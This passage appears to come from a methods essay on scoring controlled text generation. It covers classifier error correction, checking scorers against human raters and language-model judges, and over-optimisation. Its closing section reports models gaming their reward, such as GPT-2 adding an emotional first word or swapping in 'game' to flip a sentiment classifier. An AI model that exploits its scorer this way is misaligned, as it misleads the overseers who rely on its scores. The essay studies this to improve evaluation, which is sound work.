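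| DeBERTa, Yelp | 72.9% | 1.5% | 37% | 66% | 73% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 88.5% | 7.5% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| T5, SST-2 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 52% | 88% | 97% |

So a system whose texts are 90% positive could have a published score of 66% or 88%. Under DeBERTa, a perfect system would score only 73%.

Missed positives lower the score and false positives raise it. The two errors cancel out when the true rate, meaning the share of outputs that are truly positive, equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For T5 this is about 68%, so its score is too high for systems with a true rate below that and too low for systems above it. For DeBERTa it is about 5%, so its score is too low for nearly every system.

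Classifier error also shrinks the measured differences between systems. If the classifier has the same error rates on two systems' outputs, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the classifier's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. A true lead of 10 points would appear as about 7 points under DeBERTa and 9 under T5.

The same flattening can be mistaken for a defect in the texts. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (2025) measures the percentage of positive reviews at each star level and treats departures from a straight line as bias in the generated reviews. Suppose the true percentage rose evenly from 0 at one star to 100 at five stars. With DistilBERT's error rates on Yelp, the measured percentage would rise from 7.5 to 88, and unbiased reviews would seem biased.

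### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For DeBERTa's score of 65.7%, this is (0.657 − 0.015) / (0.729 − 0.015), or 90%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the algebra is the same for a sentiment classifier.

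The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by a number below 1 magnifies random error, and estimating the two error rates from hand-labelled texts adds more. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of 1,000 texts positive, and gets 90% of each kind right when tested on 100 positive and 100 negative hand-labelled texts. The corrected rate is 87.5%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives it a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, compared with 2.5 for the raw score. About four-fifths of the corrected rate's variance comes from the small hand-labelled set.

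Lee and colleagues show that a better split of the labels between positive and negative texts reduces the margin of error. When most texts are positive, sensitivity matters more than the false-positive rate, so more of the labels should go to positive texts. With 160 positive and 40 negative texts, the margin in this example falls to about 6 points.

A researcher who can collect 200 labels could also do without the classifier. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and found 87.5% of them positive, the margin of error would be only 4.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a classifier equally accurate on positive and negative texts improves on hand-labelling alone only if its accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the corrected score is more precise only when the true share of positive outputs is between about 17% and 83%. At 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. Hand-labelling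 alone is therefore often the better choice for a system whose outputs are nearly all positive, unless the researcher can reuse the classifier's error rates for many systems.

The correction most often goes wrong when error rates measured on one labelled sample are reused for other outputs. Lee and colleagues assume that the classifier's error rates depend only on whether a text is really positive. Under that assumption, the labelled sample can have a different mix of positive and negative texts from the outputs being scored, and the corrected score stays unbiased apart from a small error due to the sample's size. The assumption fails if the classifier misclassifies one system's texts more often than another's with the same true sentiment.

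In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example in which correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

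The judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 0.38 versus 0.09). When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, dividing by Gemma's difference, which was close to zero, produced an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

Sentiment classifiers are seldom that weak, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Two systems might both produce texts that are 90% positive, one writing blunt praise and the other understated praise. If a classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% detects 97% of the blunt praise and 85% of the understated praise, the systems would score 88% and 77%. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity of 91% would give 96% and 84%, which widens the gap even though the systems are equally positive.

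Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) for each system, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when either measure is low or differs between systems. He also found the PPI++ method more dependable. It makes an estimate from human labels on a sample of each system's own outputs, then refines that estimate with the classifier's labels on the remaining outputs, giving those labels less weight the worse the classifier is.

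Lee and colleagues object that such estimates are biased if the share of positive texts in the labelled sample differs from the share in the outputs as a whole. Drawing the sample at random from the system's outputs removes that problem, so PPI++ seems the safer choice for comparing a few systems, although it needs new labels for each one.

### From reviews to generated text

Lorandi and Belz's results suggest that the Yelp error rates do not hold for generated text. They asked each system for equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Even a perfect system could score no higher than the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, because the classifier mislabels some texts. The three classifiers' accuracies on Yelp average 90.5%, but Prior CTG, which steers GPT-2 with learned prefixes, averaged 92.6% under the same classifiers, and DisCup averaged 91.5%.

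Scores this high are possible only if the classifiers made fewer errors on these systems' texts than on Yelp reviews. Steered text may express sentiment more blatantly than customers do. The systems may also have learned to produce text that is easy for such classifiers to label, whether or not readers would agree with the labels. In either case, correcting these scores with the Yelp error rates would give a success rate above 100%.

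A classifier's errors can also increase when it scores text from a new source. Zheng and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which the relation between a text and its true label is the same everywhere, but the mix of texts differs between sources. A classifier trained on one source can pick up cues that go with the label only in that source. For example, if rude comments on a forum contain more grammatical mistakes, the classifier can learn to treat bad grammar as evidence of rudeness and miss rude remarks that a language model writes in perfect grammar.

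The researchers tested this with toxicity rather than sentiment. They used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training set and to the non-toxic comments in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the true labels to make the grammar cue more useful. A BERT classifier trained on this data got only 6% of the test comments right. This shows how far a false cue can mislead a classifier, but the researchers designed the cue to be as misleading as possible.

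Their more realistic experiment used about 2,000 texts that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Half continued sentences from the web. The rest came from a template that asked for a creative but controversial or hateful statement by someone in a given profession. The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier on unaltered reader comments from a news platform. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is at best 1) was 0.54 on the web continuations and 0.16 on the template texts. Google's Perspective API also agreed less with the human labels on the template texts.

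The calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's probabilities and how often it is right, rose from 0.10 to 0.31. Some of the drop in F1 may come from a different share of toxic texts in the two sets, since F1 depends on that share even when the error rates stay the same. But the drop also varied widely between template prompts that differed by only a few words, so a classifier checked on one set of prompts may need to be checked again on the next.

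Zheng and colleagues then tried training methods that favour cues that hold across several groups of texts. Without labelled examples of the generated text, these methods brought no significant improvement. When the researchers used such examples to choose the training settings, the best method cut the calibration error on the template texts from 0.32 to 0.21 but made no significant difference on the web continuations. Anyone with those labelled examples can also use them to measure the classifier's error directly.

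Direct tests of sentiment classifiers on recent machine-written text seem to be rare, and the related evidence is mixed. *DSIPA* (2026) found that when texts were rewritten in a neutral tone, machine-written ones kept more of their original sentiment pattern than human-written ones, which suggests that sentiment is expressed somewhat differently in the two kinds of text. But *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor language models could tell machine-written product reviews from real ones.

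Length may explain part of the difference. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that each sentence of a synthetic course review carries a weak sign that it is synthetic, and that these signs add up over the whole review. A sentiment model trained only on synthetic reviews also reached about 52% of the performance of one trained on real reviews, so the difference between synthetic and real text can matter to a classifier. That was a harder task, though, in which the model had to identify the sentiment towards separate aspects of a course. Text that is recognisably machine-written may also still be easy to label as positive.

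In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for app reviews expressing particular emotions. Three of them labelled 100 of the reviews by hand, and the requested emotions matched the majority label with a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.941. If requests for positive and negative reviews are equally dependable, a researcher can generate a few hundred as a quick first test and count how many the classifier labels correctly. Such reviews are probably clearer than a weaker system's output, so a classifier that fails this test is unsuitable, but one that passes still needs a check on the real outputs.

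### Making the choice

The best classifier for a test is the one with the lowest error on a sample of the texts it will score. SiEBERT is a sensible starting point for short film-review continuations because its training sets include IMDb, where it is 96.0% accurate. On other prompts, a classifier trained only on film reviews may confuse sentiment with the style of a review and give a higher score to text that merely sounds like a favourable review. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, describe a similar problem in a method for steering text, which learns both sentiment and review style when trained on film reviews.

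Whether to use a neutral class depends on the claim being tested. If a system writes 70 positive, 20 neutral and 10 negative texts, a perfect three-label classifier scores it 70% positive. A two-label classifier may score it anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how it labels the neutral texts. Three-label models such as Hugging Face's *j-hartmann-sentiment-roberta-large-english-3-classes* are most useful when prompts often lead to factual text, because forcing a positive or negative label on that text would add noise.

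Labels are usually safer than probabilities for reporting results. The correction formula applies to labels, and they don't change when a probability moves from 0.97 to 0.99. An average probability estimates the share of positive texts only if the classifier is well calibrated, and Zheng and colleagues' results show that calibration can deteriorate sharply from one set of prompts to another. Probabilities are still useful for finding a better cut-off. DeBERTa's high precision and low recall on Yelp suggest that its cut-off for "positive" is too strict, and lowering it might recover many of the missed reviews while adding a few false positives.

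Using several classifiers gives some protection against the quirks of any one, but averaging their scores does not remove their errors. With the Yelp error rates, a system whose outputs are 90% positive would average 78% under the three classifiers, which is further from the true figure than the 88% T5 gives alone. A majority vote would do better, with a sensitivity of about 96% and a false-positive rate below 1% if the classifiers made their mistakes independently.

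The classifiers are unlikely to be independent, however, since DistilBERT and T5 were both trained on SST-2. Lorandi and Belz decided against majority voting because DeBERTa correlated least with the other two, which would therefore dominate the vote. On Yelp this would have helped, because those two were more accurate. Reporting each classifier's score separately avoids the problem and shows how much the result depends on the choice of classifier.

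## Checking the scorer against human readers and language-model judges

A classifier's error rates on customer reviews may not hold for text that a language model writes. The surest way to check is to have people rate a sample of the outputs and compare their ratings with the classifier's scores. Many researchers now have another language model rate the outputs instead, which is much faster, but they then need to check that model's ratings too.

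### Collecting the ratings

The sample should be random, cover every system in the comparison and use the same prompts for all of them. If researchers check the scorer only on the best system's outputs, they may miss quite different errors on the others. Fifty texts from each of six systems would be a reasonable start.

The question raters answer has to match the attribute being tested. If the claim is that a system writes more positive text, raters should say whether the writer expresses a favourable opinion. If they are asked "Is this a good review?", they may judge the prose as well. They also need one answer option for mixed or neutral text and another for text that makes no sense. It is usually better not to tell raters which attribute the system had to produce, because a rater who expects praise may look for it.

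Several people should rate each text independently, seeing the texts in random order and without the systems' names. Researchers often report the raters' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement may be low because the raters were careless, the question was vague, or many of the texts are ambiguous. Reading a few of the disputed texts usually shows which.

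### Single texts and whole systems

Researchers can correlate the scores with the ratings in two ways. A text-level correlation uses the score and rating of each text. A system-level correlation uses the average score and average rating of each system's outputs.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose three systems write ten texts each, and readers find 4, 5 and 6 of them positive, respectively. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many texts both the scorer and the readers label positive.

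| | Readers | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 4 (2) | 6 (4) |
| System B | 5 | 5 (2) | 5 (5) |
| System C | 6 | 6 (4) | 4 (4) |
| Text-level correlation | | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| System-level correlation | | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Scorer 1 matches the readers on only 16 of the 30 texts but ranks the systems in the correct order. Scorer 2 matches them on 26 but reverses the order, because its four mistakes raise system A's total and lower system C's.

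Real tests use far more texts. Averaging over hundreds of them reduces random errors, so even a weak scorer can rank systems correctly, but errors that consistently favour one system's style remain.

Text-level correlation matters when a scorer is used as a training reward or a filter, because it then acts on single texts. For a results table that compares systems, the relevant measure is system-level correlation, which a study with five or six systems can estimate only roughly.

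Both correlations also depend on the mix of texts. Take a scorer that labels 90% of positive texts and 90% of negative texts correctly. If half the texts are positive, its text-level correlation with the truth is 0.80. If 95% are positive, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the scorer is just as accurate. A low correlation on a set of very similar outputs is therefore weak evidence against a scorer, and researchers should report the error rates next to it. Error rates can also show that a scorer's results are consistently too low, which a correlation cannot.

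### Two early checks

In a well-known system-level check, *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) compared seven style-transfer systems on three datasets. The systems had to reverse the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews and make factual image captions romantic or humorous.

For each dataset, crowdworkers rated every system's output for 400 examples on scales from 1 to 5, including one for how well the output matched the requested attribute. The researchers also trained a classifier for each dataset on the same sentences the systems had learned from, and measured the share of outputs it assigned to the requested attribute. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the classifier and the crowdworkers ranked the seven systems.

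| Dataset | Rank correlation | Range of the systems' average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.991 | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| Captions | 0.982 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| Amazon | −0.036 | 2.8 to 3.4 |

On Amazon reviews, the researchers' strongest method had the highest average rating for sentiment, 3.4, but ranked fifth of seven on classifier score, with 48.0%. An older system, CrossAligned, had the highest classifier score, 74.1%, but an average rating of only 2.9.

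Li and colleagues read the outputs and found a likely cause. Some kinds of product on Amazon get mostly good reviews and others mostly bad ones, so a classifier can learn to predict sentiment partly from the product. Style-transfer systems break that link by design, for example by writing a complaint about a product that people usually praise. The classifier then gets conflicting evidence from the product and the complaint.

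The published ratings fit this explanation. CrossAligned tends to replace the original content with a common phrase in the right tone, which removes the misleading product words. Across the seven systems on Amazon, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and readers' ratings of how well the content was kept was about −0.64, so systems that kept more of the content, as the task required, tended to get lower classifier scores. On Yelp, the correlation was only about −0.2.

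With only seven systems, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.75. The Amazon systems also had similar ratings, which makes any ranking of them less certain. But the ratings of the caption systems were not much further apart, and the classifier ranked those systems almost exactly as readers did. Pooling all three datasets gives a correlation of 0.81, which would have hidden the failure on Amazon.

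*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) made a text-level check on open-ended generation. The researchers had four systems generate three positive and three negative continuations of each of the 15 short prompts in PPLM's sentiment test, producing 360 texts averaging 54 words. Crowdworkers rated the four systems' outputs alongside a fifth text that the researchers had damaged, for example by shuffling its sentences. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who rated the damaged text above the others, and kept five valid ratings per text. This filter probably catches careless ratings of coherence better than careless ratings of sentiment, since a favourable review remains favourable when its sentences are shuffled.

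Krippendorff's alpha for the sentiment task was 0.626, slightly below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considered the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The crowdworkers earned 6 cents for reading and rating about 270 words, which gave them little incentive to take their time.

The paper's proposed metric, also called CTRLEval, needs no labelled training data. To score sentiment, it adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to the text and compares the probabilities that a language model gives to "good" and "bad" in the gap. It combines 72 variants of this comparison. Its text-level correlation with the average sentiment ratings was 0.286, higher than that of the other metrics, including a BERT classifier that had reached 94% accuracy on IMDb reviews. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, had almost no correlation with the sentiment ratings, as expected,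 because it does not take the requested attribute into account.

On topic control, the rank correlations were 0.40 for CTRLEval and 0.28 for the classifier. So a classifier can be highly accurate on its own test set while its scores correlate only weakly with readers' ratings of generated text. The correlation may be weak partly because of the mix of texts, since all four systems were meant to produce the requested attribute.

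Both checks are now mainly of historical interest because they used systems far less fluent than current language models, and old classifiers. But the cause of the Amazon failure remains, because training texts can still link a subject with a sentiment.

### Language models as judges

The current alternative to a trained classifier is a language-model judge, a general model prompted to answer a question about the text. Researchers can give the judge a written definition, such as "the writer recommends the film", and add a label for mixed or meaningless text without training anything. CTRLEval's "good" or "bad" question was an early version of this approach.

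Researchers sometimes validate a classifier by showing that a judge agrees with it. Lorandi and Belz (2026) did this for topic control in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*. They trained small add-on modules for three language models, some on the news dataset AG News and some on the encyclopedia dataset DBpedia, and combined the modules in several ways. Their control score was the average of three classifiers, all trained on AG News, so it might have been biased toward modules trained on the same data.

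To test for this, Lorandi and Belz had Command R+, a general language model from Cohere, classify the same outputs. Its control scores correlated with the classifiers' at 0.915 to 0.955, depending on the test set, and the best systems were largely the same. They concluded that the classifiers' training had not significantly distorted the results.

The ranking does look safe, but the sizes of the differences do not. These are the scores for modules attached to Llama 3 8B, on prompts from AG News:

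| Scorer | AG News module | DBpedia module | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classifiers | 90.7% | 71.7% | 19 points |
| Command R+ | 84.5% | 78.8% | 6 points |

The lead also shrinks for the other two language models, from 20 points to 10 and from 26 to 15. This need not lower a correlation, which stays the same when all the gaps shrink in proportion. The classifiers may have exaggerated the lead by giving higher scores to text that resembles AG News. Command R+ may instead have understated it, since a scorer that makes more mistakes narrows the differences between systems. The study collected no human ratings, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

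A classifier and a language-model judge can agree with each other but not with human readers, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 15 of 100 reviews are sarcastic and both scorers wrongly label them positive. If each also mislabels two reviews that the other gets right, the scorers agree with each other on 96 reviews, but each agrees with readers on only 83. Comparing a classifier with a judge is still a useful and inexpensive first check, because low agreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

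The direct test of a scorer is criterion validity, here meaning agreement with human labels. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement for language-model judges on five tasks, including text simplification, chatbot helpfulness and travel planning. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B the same instructions that human annotators had received, then compared the models' rankings with the annotators' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

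The judges' tau values ranged from 0.025 to 0.334. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.334 means that the judge and people order two outputs the same way about 67% of the time. These figures don't predict how well a judge would do on a sentiment test, because sentiment is probably easier to judge than the quality of a travel plan, and both models are well behind the best current ones. But they show that a judge with the right instructions can still order two outputs differently from people about a third of the time or more.

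The researchers' own method, AutoMetrics, has a language model propose criteria for the task, adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and uses regression to find the weighted combination that best predicts human labels. With Qwen-3-32B, its tau values were between 0.145 and 0.382, higher than the plain judge's on all five tasks. In tests on three of the datasets, using more than about 80 labelled examples brought little further gain. A team that has collected ratings to check a judge could use some of them to improve the judge, as long as it keeps the rest for the final check.

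A judge's agreement with human readers can be weak evidence of its ability if a crude scorer would agree with them about as often. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, where guessing would match 50%. For sentiment, the crude scorer could count words like "great" and "awful". If this count agrees with readers on 85% of the texts and the judge agrees on 87%, the judge's figure is poor evidence that it can handle anything harder than obvious praise and abuse.

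### Testing whether the verdict follows the attribute

Chen and colleagues also propose a test that looks for the cause of a verdict. They edit a text slightly and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. Invariance is the share of edits that leave the verdict unchanged when they should. Sensitivity, in this test, is the share of edits that change the verdict when they should. (This is a different measure from a classifier's sensitivity in the previous section.)

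Invariance and sensitivity have to be interpreted together. A judge that always answers "positive" has perfect invariance but zero sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

The study applied the test to exaggeration in scientific claims. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Neutral edits changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and an edit stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed that it had the intended effect.

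The seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that made it more certain. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 56%.

The choice of cut-off explains part of the low sensitivity. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score, then set a cut-off at which at least 90% of neutral edits left the verdict unchanged. This makes the judges comparable, but requiring more invariance generally lowers sensitivity. Most of the judges were also small, fast models, and an exaggerated claim is subtler than a bad review. High consistency was very little evidence that a judge was tracking the right property, and this result carries over to sentiment.

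The neutral edits also needed human checking. In a first batch of 46 sentences with added filler, a majority of readers thought that 67% had changed in meaning, because phrases such as "as is well known" add a claim. The researchers filtered out such phrases and tried again, but they dropped the padded sentences because readers still disagreed too much about them.

For sentiment, the edits are easy to write. A researcher could start from "The acting in this French thriller is superb" and make these changes:

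| Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| "superb" becomes "dreadful" | The label changes |
| "is superb" becomes "is anything but superb" | The label changes |
| "French" becomes "Korean" | The label stays |
| "thriller" becomes "romance" | The label stays |

The test works on trained classifiers as well as judges, and it would probably have revealed the fault in the Amazon classifier. Swapping the product in a review would sometimes have changed the label when it shouldn't have, and reversing the opinion of the same product would sometimes have left the label unchanged. A hundred pairs of each kind are enough to find a fault of that size, with a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. The starting sentences should come from the systems under test, since a scorer may handle neat invented sentences better than real outputs.

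Ryan and colleagues use a similar pair of measures, sensitivity and stability, for graded scores. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened texts that score below the original, so a random scorer gets 50%. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after an edit that should not affect quality. AutoMetrics had a sensitivity of 81% to 98% on the three datasets in this test.

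On those datasets, its tau values with human labels were only 0.316 to 0.365. Detecting that a text has been damaged is evidently much easier than ranking undamaged texts as people would. Robustness tests are good for exposing bad scorers, but a scorer that passes one still needs to be compared with human readers. A language model devised the damage in this test, whereas people decided which edits counted in the study by Chen and colleagues.

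### When the human ratings are noisy

One objection is that human ratings are a poor standard because people disagree with one another. A low correlation between the scorer and the ratings may therefore be due to disagreement among the raters rather than a flaw in the scorer.

The effect of noise depends on how many ratings are averaged. If we treat Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability *a* of a single rating, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *ka* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*). For Ke and colleagues' sentiment ratings, with *a* = 0.626 and *k* = 5, that gives 0.89. Even a perfect scorer could then reach a correlation of only about 0.94, the square root of 0.89. Dividing CTRLEval's correlation of 0.286 by 0.94 corrects for the noise and gives 0.30, so disagreement among raters explains almost none of CTRLEval's weak correlation with their ratings.

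Noisy ratings can also show which of two systems is better. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers pairs of sentences from two similar controlled generators and asked them to pick the more natural one. Ten people judged each of 500 pairs, and the researchers repeated the experiment on another day. Agreement was low both times, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.27 and 0.38. If raters chose each system about equally often, two of them agreed on roughly 64% and 69% of the pairs. Raters still preferred the same system overall in both runs.

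The researchers then resampled these answers to find which method needed the fewest labels to reach a decision at a nominal 99% confidence. Collecting one rating per pair, spread over many pairs, took an average of 273 labels in the first run and 187 in the second. Collecting seven ratings per pair and taking a majority vote took just over 500 in both. However, in 5% of the resampled experiments from the first run, the single-rating method used all 500 pairs without reaching a decision. The true confidence is probably a little below 99%, because the rule checks for a winner after every label and so has many chances to stop on a result that is due to luck.

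The number of ratings to collect per text depends on their purpose. One rating on each of 500 texts usually ranks systems more reliably than five ratings on each of 100, because it averages over more of the variation between texts. Researchers need several ratings per text to check a scorer on individual texts or to measure agreement between raters. A study can do both by collecting one rating for most texts and five for a random subset.

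The other objection is that ratings from different studies are rarely comparable. Li and colleagues found that raters judged a sentence largely relative to the other sentences in front of them and to the examples in the instructions, so an average of 3.4 on Amazon reviews can't be compared with a 4.0 on Yelp. To deal with this, they had the same worker rate every system's output for a given sentence. Checking a scorer needs only this kind of comparison within a batch. The objection does apply to reusing old ratings for new systems, so a researcher who adds a system later should have people rate its outputs alongside some of the earlier ones.

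## Finding text that satisfies the scorer but not the reader

Checking a scorer against human ratings shows only how well it works on the kind of text that people rated. If researchers train a model to raise the score, the model starts writing different texts, and the earlier check may not apply to them. A text can get a high score because readers would find it positive or because of an error in the scorer, and training favours both kinds. Texts that score higher than readers would rate them therefore tend to become more common as training goes on.

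Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy metric after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or started to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Picking the best of n texts

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n texts and the highest-scoring one is selected. Suppose readers' ratings of a model's texts follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the readers' rating plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation. Score and rating then correlate at 0.71, which would pass many validity checks.

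| Texts to choose from | Score of the chosen text | Readers' rating | Readers' rating if 1 text in 100 has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

In the second and third columns, half of the apparent gain is always error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula, in which the real share of the gain is the variance of the true quality divided by the combined variance of the quality and the error. Under these assumptions, choosing text by its score exaggerates the improvement but never makes the text worse.

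The last column adds a systematic flaw. One text in 100 has a feature, perhaps a string of praise with no real sentence around it, that makes the scorer rank it above all other texts, though readers rate it at 3. Reader ratings now peak at batches of about ten texts and then fall, because a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed text, which the scorer would pick. A human check of 300 random texts before selection would include only about three flawed ones, few enough to be mistaken for ordinary error.

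### Small edits that flip a classifier

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) describe such a flaw in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*. They trained GPT-2 to reverse the sentiment of reviews, rewarding it for scoring well with a sentiment classifier and for keeping the original meaning. When they left out two further rewards, for fluency and for resembling real sentences, the model trained on Yelp reviews put a strongly emotional word at the start and changed little or nothing else. Another version of their model rewrote one sentence as "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress".

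The shortcut improved every automatic score. Compared with the same model before this stage of training, classifier accuracy rose from 91.7% to 95.2%, and perplexity (lower is better) fell from 392 to 353. BLEU, which measures word overlap with rewrites by people, rose from 18.7 to 20.7, though it favors small edits so strongly that an unchanged copy of the input scored 22.5, higher than any of the systems. When the researchers deleted the first word of each output, classifier accuracy fell from 95.2% to 58.4%.

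On Amazon reviews, the model used the link between products and sentiment that Li and colleagues had noticed. The word "game" appears 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and 58 times in the positive ones, so the model could make a review negative by changing just a noun, as in "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". It wrote "game" 291 times when rewriting 500 positive reviews. This version reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the researchers' final model, which seldom did this, and 43% for rewrites by people.

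Human ratings confirmed that the classifier was a poor guide here. A rival system, Tag&Gen, had a classifier accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 62.2% for the final model, yet readers rated the final model slightly higher for sentiment (2.09 against 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 3).

Open-ended generation has similar shortcuts. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) includes random samples from models trained to write very negative text. A model trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, wrote "It's like crap . I hate it so much . It just sucks .", which passed the classifier. The paper's own method produced more natural complaints, such as "I had a horrible day in my life", but some of its samples failed the classifier, so it would get a lower control score.

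### When most of the remaining high scores are wrong

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to a toxicity score as it approaches its best possible value. They used Google's Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments to estimate the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

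They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on web text, and tried three methods of making its output less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cut-off left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** The model writes up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a separate BERT classifier scores below 0.01. If none qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest score.
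- **Steering with PPLM.** They used the method described earlier, with a small classifier trained to recognise toxic text.

For the automatic test, each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each for every prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
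| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The best earlier result, from GPT-2 with PPLM, was 49% on toxic prompts and 17% on non-toxic ones.

The researchers then had people judge 300 longer continuations from each version, with at least three raters per text. They included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the results to compensate. People's ratings showed that the methods reduced toxicity, and the versions' average human ratings mostly followed their average Perspective scores. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic after detoxification than before. With the strongest methods, most texts that Perspective flagged were false positives.

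Many of the flagged texts mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on unfiltered data, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

Some of the rise in false positives would happen even if no method had exploited the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, about 17% of the flagged texts are harmless, but if only 0.5% are toxic, that share rises to about 82%. Lowering the score further with the same classifier would then mostly mean removing harmless text.

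The correlations with human ratings are harder to interpret. Perspective's text-level correlation fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 after the strictest training filter, which used Perspective scores, while the BERT classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. After the output filter, which used BERT, Perspective's correlation fell to 0.35 and BERT's rose slightly to 0.62. The first result is what we would expect if a scorer loses validity when a method optimises against it, but the second is not. Changes in the mix of texts probably explain part of both results.

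### The cost to text about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues measured side effects by the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts real text less well. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters. Raters barely noticed the difference and found its continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

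The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Filtering also harmed predictions of text about minority ethnic groups more than text about European Americans. The harm was greatest for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict before filtering.

Tweets in African-American English also lost more than tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Perspective probably contributed, because it scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, against 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective rated the continuations of African-American English as more toxic. Human raters found no clear difference, although with only 100 texts per group they could have missed a small one.

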